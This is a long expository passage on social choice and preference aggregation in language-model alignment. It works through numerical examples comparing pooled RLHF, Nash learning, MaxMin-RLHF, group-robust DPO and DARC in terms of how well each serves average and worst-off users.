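In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's theorem, the economist Peter Diamond argued that such chances matter morally. Suppose Ann and Bob both need an item that only one can have, and they would benefit equally from it. One policy gives it to Ann, and the other decides by coin toss. Harsanyi's sum is the same either way, because one person gets the item, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. He accepted that individuals should judge gambles by their possible outcomes, as expected utility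 theory requires. But he denied that society must do so, since how a decision is reached may also matter. He therefore rejected the theorem's second premise.

A defender of Harsanyi can answer that if Bob loses the toss, he ends up with nothing, just as he would have without it. The argument for tossing a coin also seems to recommend tossing forever. If a toss is better than simply giving the item to Ann, then when Ann wins, the planner faces the same choice and has the same reason to toss again. The economist Mark Machina replied with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she can say that he has already had his chance. That is a good reply, but it makes a fair decision depend on what happened earlier, so the planner has to keep a record and decide how far back it should go.

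Equal chances are also a poor answer when people's needs differ. Tossing a coin between a caller in cardiac arrest and one with a sprained ankle would treat them equally, but it would be plainly wrong. John Broome has argued that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. On his view, when claims are equal but the good can't be divided, a lottery is better than favouritism but worse than giving everyone a share.

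The difference matters most when a decision repeats. Suppose a city has ten similar zones and can cover nine of them each day for 30 days. Under all three methods in the table, every zone has a one in ten chance of being uncovered if an emergency happens there on a randomly chosen day.

| How the city chooses the uncovered zone | Uncovered days for the worst-off zone |
|---|---|
| One draw for the whole month | 30 |
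| A new draw every day | About 6 |
| Strict rotation | 3 |

Anyone who cares only about chances before the first draw has no reason to prefer one method to another. But the single draw leaves one zone without cover for a month, which most people would find much worse than three days without cover for everyone. So equal chances are not enough if the city could have spread the bad days evenly. When sharing is impossible, as with a single organ for transplant, a lottery may be the fairest method available for people with equal claims. Similarly, leximin selection for citizens' assemblies raises the lowest chances of a seat, but most volunteers still don't get one.

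### Who can be the worst-off group?

A max-min planner can help the worst-off users only if its data distinguish them from other users. Suppose each cell of this table represents the same number of an assistant's users and shows the share of answers they find satisfactory.

| | English speakers | Welsh speakers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone users | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Computer users | 65% | 95% | 80% |
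| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Both language groups are at 80%, and so are both device groups. An operator who compares only languages or only devices therefore has no worse-off group to help under max-min, although half of all users are at 65%. The problem appears only when the operator divides users by language and device together. But finer groups contain fewer people, and with many small groups, one may rank last by chance, as in the earlier example of 20 equally satisfied groups.

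Even with the right groups, it can be hard to see how an individual fares. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant 50 questions each in a month, and 2% of the answers are useless. Those 1,000 bad answers could be spread out so that everyone gets one, or they could all go to the same 20 people, perhaps because the assistant can't understand the way they write. The average answer and the worst answer are the same in both cases, so a mean or max-min objective over answers would score them equally. An operator that adds up each person's results over the month would see the difference. Comparing group averages would probably miss the 20 people if they are scattered across large groups, and an operator that doesn't link each person's conversations can't identify them at all.

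## Does training on pooled preferences maximise the average user's benefit?

Standard RLHF trains a language model to achieve a high average score from a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons. This differs from the mean objective, which averages users' utilities rather than the reward model's scores. The difference hardly matters if users mostly want the same things, but it can matter a great deal if they disagree and some feel more strongly than others, as in the earlier example of an option that 70% of users slightly prefer and 30% strongly dislike.

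### Why strong preferences count for too little

The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, a user who compares answers y and y′ chooses y with probability

P(y over y′) = σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here u is the user's utility, between 0 and 1, and β is the *temperature*, which measures how reliably the user picks the better answer. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and the user makes fewer mistakes as β rises. This reverses the usual convention, in which a higher temperature means more randomness. Reward modelling applies this formula to the whole population, as though everyone had the same utilities.

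Suppose the temperature is 10 and users fall into two groups.

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, 60% | 0.3 | 0 | 95.3% |
| Second group, 40% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.36 | 57.2% |

A wins about 57% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. But B gives users twice as much utility on average, a difference of 0.18.

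The cause is the shape of the curve σ, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Someone who prefers B by 0.3 already chooses it 95% of the time, so a stronger preference can raise that rate only slightly. If the second group preferred B by 0.3 instead of 0.9, A would win 59% of comparisons. Tripling the strength of their preference lowers A's share by less than two percentage points. If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, from 0 at −1 to 1 at +1, A would win only 41% of comparisons and the reward model would correctly favour B.

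Less reliable users would give the developer better information in this example. B wins most comparisons at any temperature below about 5.2, because users' choices stay closer to the steep part of the curve. A temperature of 10 is rather high, since it implies that a user would pick the worst possible answer over the best only once in 22,000 tries. At a temperature of 4.6, where that happens 1% of the time, A would win just under half of the comparisons. But the problem can occur with less reliable users too. If the groups made up 65% and 35% of users, A would win 52% of comparisons even at 4.6, although B would still be better on average by 0.12.

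### How much of the average can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's *distortion*. This is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A policy here assigns a probability to each answer. In the example, a policy that always gives A achieves an average utility of 0.18 when 0.36 was possible, a ratio of 2.

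They prove that some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. D is the curve's slope at its steepest point divided by its average slope up to the largest possible difference in utility, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line.

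Suppose the temperature is 10, and 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from every other answer. The remaining users get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The few strong preferences then balance the many weak ones, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. No method can find the special answer from these data except by luck, although its average utility is five times that of any other answer.

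*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion, D. Developers who use it model how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than scoring each answer, and then look for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Suppose three equally large groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Any ranking would have to break this cycle arbitrarily, whereas Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

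The table compares the guarantees when there is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Temperature | Chance of choosing the worst answer over the best | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF's true worst case lies between the values in the two columns, and at high temperatures it is at least about twice that of Nash learning. These figures are worst-case bounds, and typical losses may be much smaller. Like RLHF, Nash learning does not measure how strongly people feel. With only two answers, it chooses whichever wins more comparisons, so it also chooses A in the 60/40 example.

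Nash learning also keeps its guarantee when training penalises moving away from the original model, provided the comparison is with the best policy that stays as close to that model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the guarantee can hold within many overlapping groups of users at once.

### A reward model as a voting rule

RLHF does worse because its reward model behaves like the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it would win against a competitor drawn at random from the training answers. Halpern and colleagues show that if the reward model can score each answer freely, the best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers in Borda order.

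An answer's score therefore depends on which other answers it was compared with. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B, and the training data also contain C, a clumsy paraphrase of B. Everyone prefers B to C, and the same 60% prefer A to C. If all pairs are equally common, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C, so the reward model ranks B above A. Without C, A would rank first, although users' preferences between A and B would be the same. Language models constantly produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

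The set of competing answers matters even more when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case, with a temperature of 10, in which one user in 5,000 likes only answer b. Everybody else gets a utility of 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c, and both almost always lose. But b wins about 25 times in 100,000 and a about 22 times, because the few users who like b choose it every time. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a's average utility is 500 times as high. This does little harm if the language model can give answer c, which scores highest. If the original model almost never gives c and the penalty keeps it that way, training can push the model towards b.

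In cases like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with the temperature, and has no upper limit if the developer can make the choice of comparison pairs lopsided enough. The construction is contrived, since it needs training answers very unlike the ones the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the training answers match the model's own. That question is more relevant to developers who sample their training answers from the model itself.

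A practical reward model also can't score each answer independently, because all the scores come from one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less, because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons may get that pair wrong. This violates the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that what is better for everyone is better overall, which is close to a minimal requirement for any rule that combines preferences.

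### What information would help

If a user answered the same question repeatedly, the developer could learn how strongly they felt. Someone who prefers B slightly will sometimes choose A, while someone who strongly prefers B hardly ever will. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions are necessary. If p is the chance that a user picks the first of two answers, the difference in that user's utility is

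(1/β) × [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …].

One comparison per user is enough to estimate the first two terms, because p² − (1 − p)² equals p − (1 − p). The third term requires three comparisons, since p³ is the chance that the user picks the first answer three times in a row. More repetitions let the developer estimate more terms, and the terms left out shrink exponentially as the number of repetitions grows. The number of repetitions needed to rank answers whose average utilities differ by at least Δ therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. Estimating each user's preference and averaging the estimates can require a number of repetitions that grows with 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao also give a method that picks the number of repetitions at random for each user and task. In one set of simulations, it used between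 1 and 2.24 repetitions on average.

The result is encouraging, but it assumes that a user's repeated choices are independent, and a real person may remember their last choice. The number of repetitions needed also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 10, a user who prefers B by 0.9 would choose A about once in 8,100 tries, and one who prefers B by 0.5 would choose A about once in 150, so a handful of repetitions would hardly distinguish them.

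The method also assumes that the temperature is known and the same for everyone. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, annotators differ in attention and consistency as well as in values. A user with a temperature of 3 who prefers B by 0.9 chooses it just as often, on average, as one with a temperature of 9 who prefers it by 0.3. No number of repeated choices would reveal which of them cares more, which brings back the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's. Halpern and colleagues mention the time people take to choose as another possible clue, and a developer could also ask for ratings, though these are hard to compare between people too.

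Several comparisons from each user can help, even if they concern different answers. But Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. A developer who wants a better guarantee must therefore sometimes choose such an answer. That follows from caring about how much people benefit, but it may be hard to defend to the majority who voted against the answer.

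Most existing datasets contain little information about each user. Aiyer and Shao note that an early 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The site ranked models with the same fitting procedure used for reward models, so Gölz and colleagues' results apply there too, and the top-ranked model may not be the one that helps the average user most.

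### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the usual data but change how the developer fits the reward model. They show that, in a standard model with normally distributed differences between answers, RLHF learns a weighted average of users' preferences. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs of answers, where p is the user's chance of choosing the first answer. For a given pair, p(1 − p) is 0.25 if the user is equally likely to choose either answer and about 0.01 if the user chooses one of them 99% of the time, so the people who care most or know most have the least influence.

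Their *sign estimator* looks for scores that rank as many pairs as possible in the same order as the users who compared them, ignoring predicted probabilities. For each pair, this means ranking the majority's choice higher. That choice also has the higher average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. These differences then balance out, so the average determines which answer the majority prefers.

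The 60/40 example isn't symmetric, so the sign estimator would also choose A. With a single pair, it always makes the same choice as RLHF. It does better when one reward model has to fit thousands of pairs at once and can't get all of them right.

To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini play 200 people and compare responses to thousands of prompts. The personas were based on summaries of real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. The researchers represented preferences as directions in a space of response features. The angle between the estimated and the true average preference fell from 63° with RLHF to 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of response pairs that the reward model ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also beat a method that tracks who made each comparison and sorts users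 into groups.

The simulated users' disagreements didn't satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method can help even without its guarantee. But 41° is a large error, and users simulated by one language model may disagree less, or in different ways, than real users do. Halving the theoretical error also takes about eight times as many comparisons, because the error shrinks with the cube root of their number.

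### How training amplifies the majority

A reward model that slightly prefers one answer can produce a language model that gives almost nothing else. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace this to the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Write λ for the strength of the penalty, and suppose a share p of people prefer y to y′. After training, the odds of the model giving y rather than y′ are

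(original odds) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ).

Developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer y, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. If λ is 0.1 and the original model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving y are 4¹⁰ to 1, so it gives y 99.9999% of the time.

In the 60/40 example, A wins 57% of comparisons, but the trained model would give A about 95% of the time. The original model gave A and B equally often and had an average utility of 0.27. The trained model's average utility is 0.19, so training has made the average user worse off.

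Dropping the penalty would make the problem worse, because a smaller λ amplifies the majority more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty at all, the model gives only the highest-scoring answer. λ controls both how closely the model follows the original and how varied its answers are. Slocum and colleagues separate the two, with one term that rewards variety and another that keeps answers plausible by the original model's standards. If the weight on variety is 1, people's preferences enter the formula in their original proportions, so an 80/20 split stays 80/20 when the original model favours neither answer.

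Proportionality isn't always desirable. If 20% of annotators get a fact wrong, a proportional model would repeat their mistake a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues found that settings between the usual one and full proportionality worked best, and suggest that siding with the majority helps when disagreement is just noise. Proportionality also doesn't maximise average utility. A developer who knew the true utilities in the 60/40 example would always give B, for an average of 0.36. If the assistant could tell the groups apart and give each its preferred answer, the average would be 0.54.

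### Whose labels count

The makeup of the training data can also determine which answer the reward model favours. If the first group in the example supplied half of the comparisons instead of 60%, A would win only 48% of them and the reward model would favour B. A developer who recruits annotators from one country, or lets a few annotators supply most of the comparisons, therefore changes whose preferences count, often without meaning to.

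Wojtowicz and colleagues make this precise for users whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. If the questions in training resemble those in use, pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as settling each question by lottery. The lottery draws one of the people who labelled the question, with chances proportional to how many labels each supplied, and makes the choice that person would make. Their analysis assumes that the model's answers match the reward model's predicted probabilities, as they would with λ = 1 in the formula above. The stronger optimisation that Slocum and colleagues describe would favour the majority more than this lottery does.

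In such a lottery, a person's weight depends on how many labels they supply, not on how much is at stake for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss of average utility can be arbitrarily large if a small group cares intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposes. But they also prove that if people always choose the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A method that gave more weight to strong feelings would encourage people to exaggerate them.

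Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared language model answers, and calculated how each would fare under different objectives. Under both pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Harm to some individuals therefore doesn't show that a developer has failed to maximise the average. A developer can prevent such harm by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. The researchers prove that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In their data, most of the resulting reduction in the average was due to a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. These results rely on describing each answer by just 15 features, so they illustrate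 the method better than they predict effects on real users.

Standard RLHF therefore often fails to maximise the average user's benefit, even when the developer believes it does. It comes close when people broadly agree, or when those who disagree feel about equally strongly. Otherwise, it is more like an election in which some people vote more often than others and voters can't indicate how much the outcome matters to them.

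## What happens when a language model is trained for its worst-off users?

Some researchers fit a separate reward model to each user group's comparisons, instead of pooling everyone's, and train the language model for whichever group is doing worst. This is a max-min objective applied to groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that much of the later work builds on.

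### Training for the group that is furthest behind

The developer doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group. MaxMin-RLHF sorts users by the answers they choose:

1. Decide on a number of groups, say two, and start with one reward model for each.
2. For every user, work out how probable each reward model makes the choices that user actually made, and assign the user to the model with the higher probability.
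3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its own users, and repeat the second step until the groups settle.
4. Train the language model. At every step, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the model to raise it, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a user has made ten comparisons. If one reward model gives each of their choices a probability of 70% and the other gives 50%, the ten choices together are about 29 times as probable under the first model, so assigning the user to that model's group is fairly safe. After two comparisons, they would be only about twice as probable. In a test with 60 simulated users, the method had assigned everyone to the right group after four rounds.

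Sorting users by their choices can find groups that comparing them by language or device would miss. But if the developer allows only two groups when there are three, the sorting merges the third into one of the others.

The fourth step is harder to justify because it compares rewards between groups, and people's choices don't reveal the zero point or the unit of their utility. The published algorithm compares average scores directly, so a group whose scores happened to be higher overall would look better served and might never get another training step. A developer could instead measure how much each group's reward has risen since training began. That removes the arbitrary zero but ignores any disadvantage a group started with.

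### The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues first ran a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, on text from film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. GPT-2 wrote positive but long text when trained with one pooled reward model, and text that was both positive and short when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, so the test doesn't show how MaxMin-RLHF handles preferences that conflict.

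A larger experiment used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The second pair differed over whether answers should be concise or very informative, and the third over whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 simulated all the users, using a one-sentence instruction for each group.

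The researchers varied the ratio between the groups in the first pair and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

A coin toss would be right half the time. Most of the drop comes between 1:1 and 2:1, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to lose its influence. The first row also suggests that the groups were less opposed than their instructions. If they judged the same pairs and always disagreed, the two accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 137%, which means the groups agreed on at least 37% of the pairs, perhaps because one answer was simply better.

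The next table shows how often each trained model beat the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the last row, the second group in each pair is the minority.

| Training | Pupil / PhD | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

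MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was 10 to 15 points higher than the 10:1 model's for the minority and slightly higher for the majority. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 15-point gap in one pair could be luck. The same pattern in all three pairs makes luck less likely, although all three were tested on the same 50 prompts. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the responses, so the results show how well training matched GPT-4's idea of what a pupil or a PhD student wants.

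The 10:1 model is also a weak baseline. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting MaxMin-RLHF's two reward models to users split evenly between the groups, so the 1:1 model is the closer match. MaxMin-RLHF's gains over that model are between 1 and 2 points for the first group in each pair, and 8, 2 and 3 points for the second. Fifty prompts are too few to distinguish gains of that size from chance.

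### Separate rewards without max-min

All the baselines in these experiments used a single reward model. MaxMin-RLHF both separates the groups' rewards and maximises the lowest one. A developer could make only the first change and maximise the average of the separate rewards.

The difference can be large. In the earlier 60/40 example, the first group mildly prefers answer A and the second strongly prefers B. The table shows the result of training on each objective, assuming that the separate reward models measure these utilities correctly and that there is no penalty for diverging from the original model. The Nash product is the bargaining rule and is largely unrelated to Nash learning.

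| Objective | How often the model gives A | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Separate rewards, mean | 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Separate rewards, Nash product | 60% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Separate rewards, max-min | 75% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Maximizing the mean helps the minority most here, because they care three times as much as the majority. Max-min chooses A more often than the mean does, since always giving B would leave the majority with nothing. The minority therefore get a quarter of what they would under the mean, though someone who compared only the first and last rows would think max-min was the objective that helped them.

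A good experiment would train the same language model under each rule and report how every group fared. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues (2024) set up the problem this way, learning a separate reward for each party and then optimising one shared policy under the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats such rules as one family with a parameter p. The family approaches MaxMin-RLHF's objective as p goes to minus infinity. In that limit, the developer sets a level c that every reward should reach. If c differs from the best achievable minimum, the lowest reward falls short of that minimum by at most (√m + 1) times the difference, where m is the number of rewards. With four rewards, an error of 0.1 in c leaves the lowest reward at most 0.3 below the best achievable minimum. The paper also covers groups that favour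 different rules, and describes a search for a policy as close as possible to outcomes that all of them would accept.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) tested a compromise between the mean and the worst case. The method gives more weight to low rewards and less to those already satisfactory. Raters found the resulting models both more helpful and less harmful than models trained without it. But the rewards measured different qualities of an answer, so the result is evidence about balancing helpfulness with harmlessness rather than balancing the interests of different groups of users.

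### Group weights that follow the losses

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the missing control. Its method, GRPO, is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, a better-known training algorithm with the same initials. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on people's comparisons. For each comparison the loss is −log σ(βh), where h is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The loss starts at about 0.69 and falls towards 0 as the model learns to favour the chosen answer.

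Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons, while the group robust version minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. The algorithm gives each group a weight. After each comparison, it multiplies the weight of the group the comparison came from by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and takes a training step in proportion to that group's new weight. A group with a tenth of the data comes up a tenth of the time, so the algorithm counts each of its comparisons ten times as heavily.

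Suppose two equally large groups start with weights of 50%, and each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.1 × loss), then rescales the weights to total 100%. If the groups' losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5 for 50 updates, the first group's weight rises to 88%. Once the losses are equal, the weights stop changing, and if the first group's loss drops below the second's, its weight starts to fall. The weights change more gradually than in MaxMin-RLHF, which puts all the weight on one group at every step.

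In tests on artificial data, Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with an average that weights all groups equally. When the groups differed only in size, the equally weighted average came closer to their method. When the groups also had different preferences, their method's adaptive weights gave a clearly lower loss for the worst group. This is better evidence for the max-min objective itself than MaxMin-RLHF's experiments provide, although each run used only 300 comparisons.

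The researchers also trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The group robust method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. It gave extra weight to two countries, both already behind before preference training began. But each prompt named the country, so the model could give one answer for Egypt and another for Japan. The method had to divide training effort among the countries, but the model never had to choose one answer for all five.

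A group's loss can also be high because its members disagree with each other, rather than because the model serves them badly. If they split 80 to 20 on every question, no model can bring their average loss below 0.50, whereas a unanimous group's loss can fall almost to zero. Max-min training may then focus on the most divided group, even if that group's loss can't be reduced any further. The survey experiment avoided this by counting each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which left out everyone who disagreed with it.

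Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. They also offer a setting that mixes the worst group's loss with the average, for developers who find pure max-min too cautious.

### When the worst-off group is also small

Each separate reward model learns from its own group's data, so a minority's reward model has the least to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups reached rough parity only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data, the share used in the original test. With a smaller minority, the language model was still trained for the worst-off group, but the reward model was an unreliable estimate of what that group wanted.

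One remedy is to use everyone's comparisons to learn a shared layer that reduces each answer to a few traits, such as clarity or warmth. Each group then has its own weights for those traits. If the underlying model describes an answer with 4,000 numbers and the shared layer reduces them to 8 traits, a small group's comparisons have to determine only 8 weights instead of 4,000. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this method improved win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest advantage for small minorities. It resembles pulling a small group's estimate towards the overall average and has a similar weakness, because the shared traits may leave out something that only a minority cares about.

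Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their framework, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. Such a group may just have weak preferences, which would make it a strange one to prioritize. This is another reason to check what a reward model's scores mean before calling anyone the worst off.

### Answers that divide people less

Some methods avoid groups altogether and look at how widely people's ratings of an answer vary. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the language model as it is. It writes several candidate answers to a prompt, and DARC picks the one with the highest value of

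V = −(1/β) · log(average of e^(−βR)),

where R is a person's rating and the average runs over raters. Zou and colleagues call this the entropic value. When β is close to 0, V is almost the mean rating, and as β grows it approaches the lowest rating. For small β it is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

Suppose all raters give one answer a 7, while half give another answer a 10 and half give it a 5. The first answer has a V of 7 for any β. The second has a mean of 7.5, but its V is 7.19 when β is 0.1 and 6.90 when β is 0.2, so the choice switches from the second answer to the first somewhere between those two values of β.

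V can also be interpreted as the average rating under the most pessimistic reweighting of the raters, plus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. At β = 0.2, the raters who gave the second answer a 5 get 73% of the weight. DARC therefore gives extra weight to dissatisfied people, much as the group robust method does, but it identifies them separately for each answer. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the choice, so it doesn't matter that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Doubling all the scores can change the choice, because it has the same effect as doubling β.

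Zou and colleagues tested DARC with human ratings, using one group of raters to guide the selection and a separate group to judge the results. The table compares DARC with choosing the candidate that has the highest estimated average. DARC-ε is a variant that considers all candidates within a small margin of the best V and picks the one raters disagree about least. The last column shows the tail average over prompts.

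| Prompts and method | Average rating | Spread between raters | Average of the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, highest estimated average | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All, DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| All, DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most divisive fifth, highest estimated average | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most divisive fifth, DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| Most divisive fifth, DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

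DARC-ε's gains were largest on the prompts where people disagreed most. In the most divisive fifth, raters scored its answer higher than the standard one on 51 of 100 prompts, lower on 4 and the same on 45. In the least divisive fifth, the two answers tied on 80.

The average rose as well, which is surprising because no method could have beaten the standard one on that measure if its estimates of every candidate's average rating had been correct. Some of those estimates must have been wrong, and DARC must have avoided some answers whose ratings were overestimated. This is a benefit, but protecting dissatisfied people can still lower the average. In automated tests scored by a reward model, the average usually fell. With Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, it went from 4.52 to 4.25.

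The worst 10% in these results are the worst prompts, not the worst-off users. A user who dislikes the chosen answer on every prompt might not show up in that column if the other raters were happy. DARC also can't distinguish between reasons for disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters give an accurate answer on a contested subject a 9 and the rest give it a 2, while everyone gives an evasive answer a 6. The accurate answer has the higher mean, at 6.9, but at β = 0.2 its V is 5.7, below the evasive answer's 6, so DARC picks the evasive one.

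Most operators don't have several human ratings for each candidate answer. Without them, DARC rewords the answer slightly, scores each version with a reward model, and uses the variation between scores to estimate disagreement. This estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with real disagreement between people, which fell to 0.41 after the researchers controlled for the answer's length and average score. It identified 64 of the 100 most divisive prompts. It could help an operator decide which prompts need human raters, but it is a weak substitute for their ratings.

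### Disagreement is different from uncertainty

Other methods also aim for robustness, but against errors in the preference data. Collecting far more ratings would show how the two aims differ. If ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the mean is 0.5 with 25 ratings and 0.05 with 2,500, so a penalty for uncertainty would almost disappear. DARC's penalty for disagreement at β = 0.2 would stay at about 0.6, because people would still disagree.

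Nash learning relies on estimates of how often people prefer each answer to each other one, and a narrow lead may be due to chance. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for this uncertainty by training for the least favourable preference rates within a chosen distance of the estimates. In summarisation tests, outside language models judged its output better than ordinary Nash learning's in five of six settings.

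Robust training does not protect any particular user. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the developer has enough data to be sure of it. A robust method can then favor A as strongly as an ordinary one, and the other 40% don't get what they prefer. In principle, a wide enough set of possible preferences would include the minority's. On the distance measure that Ahmed and colleagues use, A's lead disappears at 0.02, but the set has to extend to 0.92 to include a population that always prefers B. A set that wide also includes a population that always prefers A, so the developer is treating the data as almost worthless.

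*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses a tail objective in Nash learning. The main version scores an answer on how it does against the rival answers that it does worst against. An answer that beats most rivals easily but loses badly to a few therefore scores lower than one that does moderately well against all of them. The researchers report safer models with no significant loss in overall win rate. The framework can also apply the tail to annotators or groups, but the main version makes an answer harder to beat, which may not help the users who dislike it.

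### Separate answers for separate people

Many of these conflicts exist only because the developer wants one model to give everybody the same answer. A pupil and a PhD student who ask the same question don't need the same explanation. In the 60/40 example, giving each group its preferred answer works better than every rule in the table. When an assistant can easily find out what a user wants, for example by asking, personalisation is better than any compromise between the groups.

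In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained separate versions of the model Mistral-7B, each in its own training run, for users who give helpfulness 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the weight and harmlessness the rest. Merging one model trained only for helpfulness with another trained only for harmlessness takes less compute, but it gave worse results across the whole range. The researchers also point out that there is no widely accepted test of whether an answer reflects the weights a user asked for.

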